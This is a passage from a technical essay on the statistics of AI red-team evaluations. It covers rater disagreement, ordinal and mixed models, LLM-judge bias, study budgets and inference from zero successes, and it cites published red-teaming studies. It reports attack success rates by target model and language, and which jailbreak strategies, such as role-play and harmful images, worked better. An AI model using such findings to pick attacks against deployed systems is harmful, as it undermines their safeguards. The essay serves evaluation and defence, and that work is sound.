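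### NIST's comparison of 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). For each benchmark, they estimated accuracy on its own questions, treating them as fixed, and accuracy on further questions like them, treating the benchmark's questions as a sample.

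On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar estimates for each model but intervals of different widths. The simplest method averages the scores and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error. NIST reports that this method's intervals were much too wide for accuracy on the fixed benchmark, because they allow for variation in questions that do not change. They were valid for accuracy on further questions, but wider than necessary. Running each question several times and accounting for the repeats narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on further questions.

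The mixed model gains precision by making more assumptions. In its basic form, such a model assumes that question difficulties follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, and that each question's difficulty relative to the others is the same for every AI model. Under these assumptions, all 22 AI models' answers help estimate each question's difficulty. NIST says that the gain in precision holds when the mixed model is well specified, and that analysts can check some of its assumptions against the data.

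A shared order of difficulty is a reasonable approximation for science questions but much less so for jailbreaks. A red team would therefore need to add the prompt-by-target term described earlier and lose some precision.

The mixed models also separated variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models tended to answer each question consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, difficulty varied less and repeated answers were less consistent. If two attack families had these patterns, a team would learn more about the first by writing new prompts than by repeating old ones. Repeating prompts would be more useful for the second family than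 for the first.

The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Human judgments of difficulty were thus a poor guide to the models' behaviour, as the human-labelled clusters were for control codes.

### From capability tests to attacks

The strongest case for using these methods on attacks is that the data have a similar pattern to GAIA's. In the control-code set, Mamba's success rates had a standard deviation of about 35 points around a mean of 31%. The largest possible standard deviation at that mean is 46 points, which would require every prompt to succeed either always or never. A Beta-binomial model, or a logistic model with a term for each prompt, is therefore a sensible starting point for attacks too.

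The numerical settings transfer less well. The rates quoted above from the first two HiBayES examples are all about 37% or higher, and at those rates only a badly wrong prior does harm. Attack success rates are often close to zero, where a flat prior on every prompt can raise an estimate from 4% to 7%. Capability tests also usually have answer keys, whereas attack studies rely on a judge that can make mistakes. For example, a Garak rule that searches for strings can count harmless text as a success. None of the models fitted to these data includes a term for such errors.

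The attack data are limited too, because Pythia and Mamba are small base models with no training to refuse harmful requests. By the plain average, two of the four Garak sets succeeded on more than 40% of attempts against at least one target. A well-defended model would produce far more prompts with no successes. The most useful next test would be to fit each method to a small part of a large attack dataset from such a model and check the estimates against the rest, with whole attack families held back.

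## Studies with human raters, and models that include the grader

To estimate scoring errors, an analyst needs a second set of scores for the same responses. These usually come from human raters, who also disagree with one another.

### Low agreement in an early red-team dataset

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. The 324 red-teamers tried to make a model say something bad in conversation, then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers re-rated 500 attacks on each of two models.

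Agreement was low. The usual measure, Fleiss's kappa, is

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Among the three reviewers and the original red-teamer, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues counted ratings of 3 or 4 as successes and the rest as failures, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamers' own ratings. Part of the rise comes from the measure itself, because Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the categories. A 3 against a 4 counts as much as a 0 against a 4.

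Red-teamers reported success in about 35% of all attacks. If the re-rated sample had the same share, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed 77% of the time, compared with 54.5% by chance.

The attackers also differed in output and skill. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues found with a linear mixed model that some attackers were much more effective than others. They report that controlling for prolific and unusually skilled attackers did not significantly change their main results. Doing so could significantly change the results of a smaller study, so a model of human red-teaming may need a random effect for the attacker as well as the rater.

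### Multilevel models of 252 raters

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) modelled the raters in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. Their data cover 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Between 60 and 104 raters, from a pool of 252 in the United States and India, rated each conversation "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe", for a total of 101,286 verdicts.

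These categories have an order but no fixed distances between them, so the analysis used an ordinal model. Such a model assumes that each verdict reflects a position on a continuous scale of perceived harm, which cutpoints divide into categories. For rater $i$ and conversation $j$,

$$P(\text{verdict}_{ij}\le c)=\Phi(\tau_c-\eta_{ij}),\qquad \eta_{ij}=u_i+v_j+\text{predictors}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\tau_c$ is the cutpoint above category $c$, $u_i$ is the rater's strictness and $v_j$ is how unsafe the conversation seems in general. The rater and conversation effects are random effects.

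Homan and colleagues compared three models on the full data. The null model had no predictors. The linear model added race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. The intersectional model also allowed the effects of the other four predictors to vary by race.

In the null model, raters appear to differ almost as much as conversations do. The printed standard deviations are 2.33 for raters and 2.44 for conversations, but these appear to be exponentiated, since only their logarithms (0.85 and 0.89) come close to reproducing the reported share of variance explained. On that reading, an average rater has a 17% chance of answering "unsafe" for an average conversation. The chance is 45% for a rater one standard deviation stricter and 4% for a rater one standard deviation more lenient.

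The fit comparison uses the expected log predictive density (ELPD), which estimates how well a model would predict new verdicts; higher is better. The second column covers only the conversations that experts had graded for severity, and its models use that grade in place of the phase of data collection.

| Model | All data | Expert-graded subset |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and conversations only | −56,412 | −35,303 |
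| Linear effects | −47,374 | −26,554 |
| Interactions with race | −47,349 | −26,548 |
| Linear effects, raters differ in sensitivity to severity | – | −26,514 |
| Interactions, raters differ in sensitivity to severity | – | −26,510 |

The improvement of 9,038 in ELPD from the null model to the linear model is probably an artefact of missing data. A rater's demographics do not change between conversations, so the rater effects already capture them for the raters in the data. Forty-four raters did not report their race, and standard software drops incomplete rows. ELPD is a sum over verdicts, so a model fitted to about a sixth fewer verdicts would have an ELPD about a sixth closer to zero, which matches the table. The share of variance explained rose only from 58.8% to 60.4%.

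In the later rows, interactions with race improved the ELPD by 25 on the full data and by 6 on the subset. Letting each rater respond differently to severity improved it by 39. Individual differences in sensitivity therefore helped prediction more than the demographic interactions did, although the comparison has no standard errors. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the intersectional and linear models predict about equally well, but value the intersectional models for showing how the predictors interact.

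### What ten raters can support

Ten of the 252 raters identified as Indigenous. Homan and colleagues report that having at most a high school education raised these raters' tendency to answer "unsafe" far more than it did for White raters, with a ratio of 3.12. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with a small effect in the opposite direction and with an implausibly large one. Because the comparison divides ten people by education, recruiting one or two different people could change the result greatly. The ratio is the exponential of a coefficient on the normal scale, so it is not literally an odds ratio.

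The model pools raters and conversations but gives the demographic coefficients fixed, wide priors, so it does not pull such an estimate toward those for other groups the way a hierarchical model normally would. It has about 70 coefficients, so a few would look striking by chance. Drawing the group effects from a common distribution would address both problems.

Another finding about the same ten Indigenous raters has better evidence. As expert-rated severity went from benign to extreme, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 20% to 53% for Indigenous raters, but by only 11 percentage points for White raters. Each rater saw many benign and many extreme conversations, so the data show how sensitive each person was to severity. Generalizing to other Indigenous people still means relying on ten raters, from groups as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders.

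This finding also shows that leaving a source of variation out of a model can narrow its intervals. When the model assumes that all raters within a group are equally sensitive to severity, the interval for the Indigenous difference is 1.08 to 1.48. When it lets sensitivity vary between raters, the estimate barely changes, but the interval is 1.03 to 1.53, about 27% wider on the log scale.

### Four models in two languages

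In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) applied similar statistical models to red-teaming of more recent systems. They reused 363 attack scenarios written by 26 experienced red-teamers. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image, and people translated both from English into Mexican Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni each answered every version once in each language.

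That produced 5,808 responses. Nine American raters scored every English response and nine Mexican raters every Spanish one, for 52,272 ratings from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack, so "mildly harmful" was enough. The success rates below are shares of ratings:

| Target model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
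| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| All four | 27.8% | 22.6% |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, and Qwen Omni in Spanish. Ford and colleagues conclude that safety rankings do not carry over between languages and that no single correction factor could convert the English results into the Spanish ones.

They also report that success rates fell from the previous generation in three of the four model families. For Pixtral they give a drop from 62.4% to 41.2%, but the older figure is for English only and the newer one averages both languages. In English alone, Pixtral's rate fell to 50.5%, and GPT-5's rate was only one point below its predecessor's 19.2%.

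### The rating model and the success model

Ford and colleagues fitted two models. The rating model is ordinal, like Homan's, but uses the logistic distribution and four cutpoints to separate the five rating categories. Its predictors are the target model, the presence of an image and the language, in all combinations, plus the rater's age and gender. The success model is a logistic regression for whether a rating is above 1. It also lets the effects of the attack strategy, the harm category and the way the attack used the image differ between languages. Both models have random intercepts for the 363 prompts and the 18 raters.

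The coefficients have normal priors with a standard deviation of 2, and the spreads of the random effects have exponential priors with a mean of 1. Both are reasonable on the log-odds scale. The prior matters more for the spread among the 18 raters than among the 363 prompts.

The rating model assumes a predictor multiplies the odds by the same factor at every cutpoint. If Pixtral's odds of a rating above 1 are ten times Claude's, its odds of a rating above 4 must be ten times Claude's too. The English results suggest this assumption is only roughly true. Pixtral's odds ratio against Claude is 15.8 in the rating model (95% interval 14.4 to 17.4) but 22.0 in the success model (19.5 to 24.6). Pixtral therefore seems to differ from Claude more in whether raters saw any harm than in how severe they judged it.

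### Prompts vary more than models do

The prompt intercepts in the success model have a standard deviation of 1.74 on the log-odds scale. If a typical prompt succeeds 20% of the time against a given target, a prompt one standard deviation stronger succeeds 59% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation weaker succeeds 4% of the time.

To express this as a share of variance, an analyst can use the fact that a logistic model gives the leftover randomness a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. Before counting the raters, the prompts' share is

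$$\frac{1.74^2}{1.74^2+\pi^2/3}=\frac{3.03}{6.32}\approx 48\%$$

The four targets' estimated log-odds of success have a variance of about 1.1, roughly a third of the prompts' 3.03. Ford and colleagues infer that headline success rates depend heavily on which prompts a benchmark contains, and these variances support that inference. Replacing the weaker half of the prompts could change the measured success rate more than switching the target from GPT-5 to Claude.

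### No term for the response

Nine people rated each response, so the model needs a term for the response as well as the prompt-by-target term described earlier. The formula in the paper's appendix includes neither term. The prompt intercept cannot replace them because it is the same for all four targets and both languages.

The statistical model therefore treats the nine ratings as independent given the prompt, the rater and the fixed effects, so its intervals for comparisons between targets are probably too narrow. This is an inference from the published design, not a result of refitting the model.

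The rank reversal is the result most at risk. In Spanish, Qwen's rate was 3.6 points above Pixtral's, and the printed interval for the odds ratio between them corresponds to a margin of roughly 1.3 points. The gap can be checked without the statistical model by averaging Qwen's and Pixtral's Spanish ratings separately for each of the 363 prompts (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and taking the difference. The margin of error for the average difference is $1.96\,s/\sqrt{363}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the 363 differences. The gap of 3.6 points is distinguishable from zero only if $s$ is below about 35 points.

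If all raters agreed on every response and outcomes were unrelated between targets and between the two versions of a prompt, $s$ would be about 47 points. Shared prompt difficulty makes the two targets' results more alike, which lowers $s$, while similar outcomes on the text and image versions raise it. The true value could therefore be above or below 35. According to Ford and colleagues, the ratings are public, so anyone can calculate $s$.

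The larger differences exceed the margin of error. In English, Pixtral led Qwen by 19.3 points, and the margin of error would be under 5 points even with an $s$ of 47. There is therefore good evidence that Pixtral's lead disappeared in the Spanish ratings, but it is less certain that Qwen overtook it.

A better model would include both missing terms. Nine ratings per response are enough to estimate the response effects, but with only one response per version and language, the data provide less evidence about how much of those effects would recur.

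### Language or rater panel

One panel rated all the Spanish responses and another rated all the English ones, so a difference between the languages could come from the target models, the translated prompts or the raters. Ford and colleagues reject the raters as the explanation for two reasons.

Agreement was similar within the two panels (71% and 74%), but this shows only that each panel was internally consistent. Nine strict raters can agree with one another as often as nine lenient ones, so the panels may still have differed in strictness.

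Their better argument is that a panel with a uniformly higher or lower standard would shift all four targets in the same direction, but Qwen's rate rose in Spanish and Pixtral's fell. This rules out uniform strictness as the whole explanation, but the Mexican raters may still have differed from the American ones on particular content, such as the kind of answer Pixtral tends to give. Having both panels score a common set of translated responses would help separate differences between the raters from differences in how the models respond in each language.

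The evidence about attack types is weaker than Ford and colleagues suggest. They write that role-play became less effective in Spanish, with an odds ratio of 0.45, and that harmful images became more effective, with an odds ratio of 1.58. Their tables show that both numbers measure how an attack's advantage over a reference strategy changed between languages, so neither compares Spanish directly with English. Role-play's odds ratio against adding noise to the prompt was 3.21 in English and 1.46 in Spanish, and 1.46 divided by 3.21 is 0.45. For harmful images, the reference was text embedded in an image, and the odds ratios were 1.38 in English and 2.19 in Spanish.

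So in Spanish, role-play's advantage over noise shrank, and harmful images became more effective relative to embedded text. Both changes could occur whether every kind of attack became weaker in Spanish or every kind became stronger. Overall, prompts with images succeeded less often in Spanish (22.6%) than in English (26.7%). These results are not strong enough evidence for the paper's explanation that safety training covers English rhetoric and images through separate mechanisms.

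### More prompts do not replace more raters

The intervals for direct comparisons between languages are much wider than those for comparisons within a language. In the rating model, the interval for Claude's odds ratio in Spanish versus English is 0.66 to 1.71, while the interval for GPT-5 versus Claude in English is 1.61 to 1.97. The between-language intervals are wider because each language had its own panel of raters, so differences in raters' strictness don't cancel out as they do within a panel. The width of the Claude interval implies that raters' intercepts had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

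Suppose $R$ raters score the same $P$ prompts for one target. On the log-odds scale, the variance of the average is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{rater}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{PR}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{rest}}$ covers everything specific to one rater and one prompt. Adding prompts reduces the outer terms but has no effect on the middle one. The table shows what remains with unlimited prompts if the observed success rate is 20% and the claim concerns other raters like those in the study. A rater spread of 0.5 matches Ford's data, and 1.4 is roughly what Homan's null model gives after conversion to log-odds.

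| Raters | 95% interval, rater spread 0.5 | 95% interval, rater spread 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% to 46% | 1% to 89% |
| 9 | 15% to 27% | 8% to 42% |
| 30 | 17% to 23% | 13% to 30% |

The calculation uses the t-distribution, which widens the intervals most for three raters.

The two spreads probably differ because the tasks and the raters did. Ford's raters were trained annotators with shared guidelines, while Homan's were a deliberately diverse group who judged many kinds of harm. A value of 0.5 from a trained panel would be a poor guide to how the public would score the same responses.

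Comparisons between two targets are more precise when the same people score both, but raters can still differ in how large a gap they see. If that gap varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.3, this variation alone contributes a standard error of 0.1 when there are nine raters. The published standard error for Qwen against Pixtral in Spanish is about 0.05, but it comes from a model with no term for this variation.

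Ford and colleagues chose their nine English raters from a pool of 12 to match the Mexican panel in age and gender. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, a related paper by three of them (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), reports 34,848 ratings of 2,904 responses to the same prompts from the same four target models. That is 12 ratings per response, so it apparently used the full pool. Repeating the analysis for each of the 220 possible panels of nine would take little extra work and would test how much the English results depend on who was in the panel.

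None of this matters if a study makes claims only about its own raters' verdicts. A company may want only such claims if its three policy experts define what counts as a violation.

### Leniency, noise and real disagreement

Two raters can disagree for three reasons. One may be more lenient overall, either may be noisy and give a different answer on another day, or they may hold stable but different views about particular kinds of content.

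An agreement score can be the same whether raters differ in leniency or disagree for other reasons. Suppose two raters each score 100 responses. In one study, Rater 1 marks 20 as successes, and Rater 2 marks the same 20 and another 20. In another study, each marks 30, with 20 in common. The raters disagree on 20 responses in both studies, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.52, about what Ganguli and colleagues found. In the first study, the disagreement is consistent with a difference in leniency alone, which a rater intercept would capture. In the second, the raters are equally strict, so the disagreement could be noise or a real difference of opinion.

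Having the same raters score the same responses again would separate stable differences of opinion from slips. A disagreement is real if both raters repeat their earlier marks, and noise if the marks change. With only one mark per rater and response, a statistical model can estimate leniency but can't distinguish a stable individual opinion from a slip.

When many raters belong to identifiable groups, their ratings can show a pattern without repeated scoring. In one of Homan's conversations, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will wait. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. The 34-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 27 points. Random slips alone would not produce such a gap, but Homan and colleagues chose the example to illustrate disagreement, so it can't be used to estimate how common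 such gaps are.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) published the ratings behind these analyses in *DICES Dataset*. For 350 of the conversations, the same 104 raters scored every conversation. The safety experts' label conflicted with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Noise mostly averages out in a majority of 104 people and would not favour one direction so strongly, so the experts were probably applying a stricter or broader standard. A red team that calibrates its judge to experts will therefore report more successes than one that calibrates to the crowd.

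The way a study combines answers can create noise. Aroyo and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if a rater answered "yes" to any of the questions about specific harms. With 16 questions and a 1% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each, a rater would wrongly call about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

Cleaning the data can remove real disagreement along with noise. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same label or finishing suspiciously fast. When preparing the full dataset, Homan and colleagues also looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, then inspected their answers by hand before excluding anyone. Filtering on disagreement makes the remaining raters look more alike than people in general and may exclude those with a consistent minority view. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating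 sincere differences in belief from error needs more work.

### Estimating grader bias and the main result together

Researchers often check a judge against human scores in one study and use it in another. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose doing both at once. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and use "grader" for human raters and automated judges alike. The simplest version that addresses both questions is an ordinal model with

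$$\eta=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{grader}+\beta_2\,\text{target}$$

where grader is +1 for the judge and −1 for the human, and target is +1 for one AI model and −1 for the other. The judge's bias is then $2\beta_1$ and the difference between the targets is $2\beta_2$, both on the log-odds scale. The posterior for $\beta_2$ includes the uncertainty about the grader's bias, which a separate correction step would tend to lose.

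Further terms answer further questions. An interaction between grader and target shows whether a judge favours responses from its own model family, a bias that UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, the institute's summary of the work, lists among the reasons for caution. An interaction between grader and question shows whether graders disagree about particular items. With several graders, each one's effect comes from a distribution for its type:

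$$\beta_{\text{grader}}\sim\mathrm{Normal}(\mu_{\text{type}},\,\sigma_{\text{type}})$$

The difference between the two $\mu$ values is the typical gap between humans and judges. Partial pooling makes the estimates more stable for graders who scored few items.

One of the paper's examples shows how such a model can explain low agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was below zero, meaning that the graders agreed less often than expected by chance. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated leniency from the model and simulated new scores, alpha was much higher, so most of the disagreement had come from consistent differences in strictness.

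All of the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can do when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in practice. One assumption needs particular care in red-teaming. A single grader effect moves every response's log-odds by the same amount, whereas a judge's errors can go in both directions. The table compares a judge with a uniform bias of 0.8 and one that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures:

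| True success rate | Judge with a uniform bias of +0.8 | Judge with 90% TPR and 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% |

A model with one leniency term would average the second judge's opposite errors, so its estimates would be wrong for both weak and strong attacks. For success-or-failure data, modeling the false-positive and false-negative rates directly is usually safer.

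The intercept $\beta_0$ is the average over the graders in the model, so a team that wants the rate human graders would report has to predict that rate with the grader set to human.

### Adding a hand-scored subset

A red team can rarely afford to have people score every response, but it can have them score some. Let the judge score everything, and let $\theta_k$ be family $k$'s true success rate. A hand-scored response falls into one of four cells:

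| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human: success | $\theta_k\,\mathrm{TPR}_k$ | $\theta_k\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_k)$ |
| Human: failure | $(1-\theta_k)\,\mathrm{FPR}_k$ | $(1-\theta_k)(1-\mathrm{FPR}_k)$ |

For the other responses, the team knows only the column, so the probability of a flag is the sum of the left-hand cells, as in the earlier correction for judge error. The model multiplies these probabilities over all responses and estimates all its parameters together.

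Suppose a judge produced the worked dataset's 24 successes, and the team hand-scores a random ten attempts from each family. Of the 60, the judge had flagged 12, and people confirm 7 of those. Of the 48 it had not flagged, people find one real success. Ignoring the families for a moment, the estimated success rate is

$$\frac{24}{120}\cdot\frac{7}{12}+\frac{96}{120}\cdot\frac{1}{48}\approx 13.3\%$$

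The standard error is about 3.9 percentage points if the attempts are independent. The hand scores alone also give 13.3% (8 of 60), with a standard error of 4.4 points. The judge's marks on the other 60 responses therefore add about as much information as 17 more hand scores. A more accurate judge would add more, and a judge near chance would add almost nothing.

Estimates for single families are harder. Suppose the hand-scored attempts from family F include five flagged responses, three of them real, and five unflagged ones with no successes. Family F's data give a rate of $0.5\times 3/5$, or 30%. If we instead assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates in every family, the 60 hand scores give a TPR of 7/8 and an FPR of 5/52. Correcting family F's 50% flag rate with these values gives 52%. The first estimate uses only ten hand scores, and the second could be wrong if the judge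 makes more errors on this kind of attack than on others.

A hierarchical model avoids choosing between them by partially pooling the error rates:

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{FPR}_k}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_k}\sim\mathrm{Normal}(\mu_F,\tau_F),\qquad \log\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_k}{1-\mathrm{TPR}_k}\sim\mathrm{Normal}(\mu_T,\tau_T)$$

When $\tau_F$ and $\tau_T$ are near zero, the judge behaves the same way across families and family F's estimate moves toward 52%; as they grow large, the estimate moves toward 30%. Six families with ten hand scores each provide little information about either spread, so the priors matter and family F's interval should be wide. The same structure works for error rates that differ between target models, as they did for the HarmBench classifier in Wan's data.

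The team has to choose the responses for human scoring either at random or by a rule that uses only recorded information, such as scoring half of the flagged responses and a tenth of the others. If people score only the responses that someone found doubtful, and the model doesn't include the reason for that selection, the estimated error rates will describe doubtful responses only.

So far the model assumes the human scores are correct. If several people score the subset, it can estimate error rates for each of them too, an approach that goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). Their method uses the pattern of agreement among raters to infer the true labels and each rater's error rates together. It suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a response contains working exploit code. It is less suited to matters of judgment, such as rating a joke about lynching, because it would count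 the view held by fewer raters as a mistake.

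## Planning a red-team study and reporting its uncertainty

The numbers of attack families, attempts and raters largely determine how uncertain a red-team result will be, and the team has to choose them before the first attack.

### Dividing a budget of attempts

Suppose a team tests $F$ families with $m$ prompts each, tries every prompt once, and wants the average success rate over families like these. The variance of its estimate is

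$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Fm}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the families' true rates and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of one attempt within its family. More attempts on the same families shrink only the within-family term.

In the Beta(1,4) population used for the worked dataset, the family rates have a variance of 0.0267. An attempt in a family with rate $\theta$ has a variance of $\theta(1-\theta)$, which averages 0.133 over the population. Here are four designs:

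| Design | Attempts | Between-family term | Within-family term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 families of 20 | 120 | 0.0044 | 0.0011 | 7.5 points |
| 6 families of 40 | 240 | 0.0044 | 0.0006 | 7.1 points |
| 12 families of 10 | 120 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 5.8 points |
| 24 families of 5 | 120 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 4.7 points |

Doubling the attempts on the original six families barely lowers the standard error, and even unlimited attempts would leave it at 6.7 points. Spreading the original 120 attempts over twelve families lowers it to 5.8. Using more families also makes the estimate of the standard error more reliable, so the multiplier from the t-distribution falls from 2.57 to 2.20. Together, these changes shrink the margin of error from about 19 points to 13.

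Finding or inventing a new family also costs money, however. If a new family costs as much as $c$ attempts, the most efficient number of attempts per family is $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}$. With $c=20$, that is ten attempts. The money for six families of 20 attempts would then pay for eight families of ten, with a standard error of 7.1 points. The gain from using more families is therefore much smaller than in the table.

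Making few attempts per attack family also leaves each family's success rate more uncertain. If all 10 attempts in a family fail, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%, compared with 14% if all 20 fail. A team that mainly wants to find dangerous attacks could spread its first attempts across many families and use the rest on those that look most dangerous.

If the same $R$ raters score every response, and the claim is meant to apply to similar raters too, the variance has a third term, $\sigma_r^2/R$, which only adding raters can reduce. The trained raters in the study by Ford and colleagues differed with a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the log-odds scale, or roughly 8 percentage points near a success rate of 20%. With that much variation and one rater, six families of 20 give a standard error of 10.9 points. Switching to twelve families of ten lowers it to 9.9, while keeping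 the six families and adding two raters lowers it to 8.8.

### Estimating the variances from earlier results

The formula requires variances that the team doesn't know yet. Qiu tested whether earlier results can supply them, using GSM-Symbolic, the set of templated math problems. Qiu estimated the variances from templates based on 15 original questions, then used them to predict results for templates based on the other 85. The prediction was how much the score's standard deviation would grow if 100 problems came from ten templates instead of 100. Over 20 ways of dividing the questions, the median predicted ratio was 3.49 and the median measured ratio was 3.52. Individual predictions were off by −13% to +16%.

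The usual design effect predicted only 2.77, because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The evaluations with one problem per template used a large share of those available, which made their scores more stable than the textbook formula expects. If a team samples $F$ families from a fixed list of $T$, the corrected between-family term is

$$\left(1-\frac{F}{T}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{F}$$

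If the claim covers a list of twelve families, testing six of them with 20 attempts each gives a standard error of 5.8 points instead of 7.5. Testing all twelve with ten attempts each lowers it to 3.3 points, because no family is left out. The correction does not apply to claims about attacks not on the list.

Earlier results can also come from other systems. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Qiu used ten randomly chosen public submissions to predict the effect of concentrating 40 tasks in a few repositories. The prediction was within 3% of the median for the other 119 submissions in all three designs with at least two repositories. Predictions from three earlier submissions were nearly as accurate as those from ten. But the prediction is for a typical system, so a team should re-estimate the clustering once it has its own results.

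A small pilot study is less dependable. With templates from only six questions, the prediction errors on GSM-Symbolic ranged from −38% to +20%, and Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. The worked dataset's six families would therefore be a poor basis for planning the next study. The 15-question pilot also took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to plan, so a pilot is only worthwhile if a team can reuse its results.

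The intervals that Qiu widened with the pilot's estimate clearly failed for one measure, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. They covered the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Red teams often report this kind of rate, and a correction for single attempts may not work for it. Qiu also used no attack data.

### When more prompts don't improve a comparison

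A team may care more about which target is safest than about the average rate. Even if all targets face the same prompts, one may do unusually well or badly under the particular test conditions.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this problem for AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. They fitted Bayesian logistic models to 29,923 task attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine capability benchmarks. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, it is

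$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ covers models that do better on particular tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ covers models that do better with particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining noise. As the number of tasks grows, the terms with $n_i$ disappear but $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$ stays. If $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is as large as $\sigma_M^2$ and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can never exceed two-thirds.

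Hardy and colleagues found that, for ranking the underlying models, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by no more than 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helped much more, raising projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Rankings of complete systems, each with its own scaffold, had a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark, so a company comparing finished products may not need to improve reliability.

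Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000, while a balanced selection of tasks is projected to reach comparable reliability for about $19,000. The reported saving of up to 83%, however, is for a smaller selection that costs $8,144 and aims for a reliability of only 0.71.

Most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of how scaffolds affect rankings are rough. For example, one measure of whether two scaffolds rank models alike was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. A comparison with four other benchmarks supports the general approach. The pooled estimates had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with the rankings on those benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for plain average scores, although three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models.

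In red teaming, an attack tool can play the same role as a scaffold. If a tool works unusually well against one target, a thousand more prompts from that tool will confirm the advantage but won't show whether the target is weaker in general, so adding a second tool would be more informative.

### Planning for a result of zero

A well-defended target may resist every attempt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change our minds. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $q_1$ against an unsafe model and $q_0$ against an acceptable one. After $n$ independent failures, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

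$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

If an unsafe system has a 1% attack success rate and an acceptable one has 0.5%, seeing no successes on 520 prompts divides the odds that the system is unsafe by about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result divides the odds by only 1.3. When the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, lowering the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts with no successes if the unsafe rate is 1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%.

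A better attack can achieve more than extra prompts. If an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, five failures lower those odds by a factor of only 7.6. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't make a failed attack reassuring.

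Kaur recommends estimating $q_1$ with a positive control, a model that already has the dangerous capability. If a red team fails to break this model, its attack is weak, and its failure against the real target is little evidence that the target is safe. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough. As before, an adaptive campaign counts as one trial.

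### What simulations say about simpler methods

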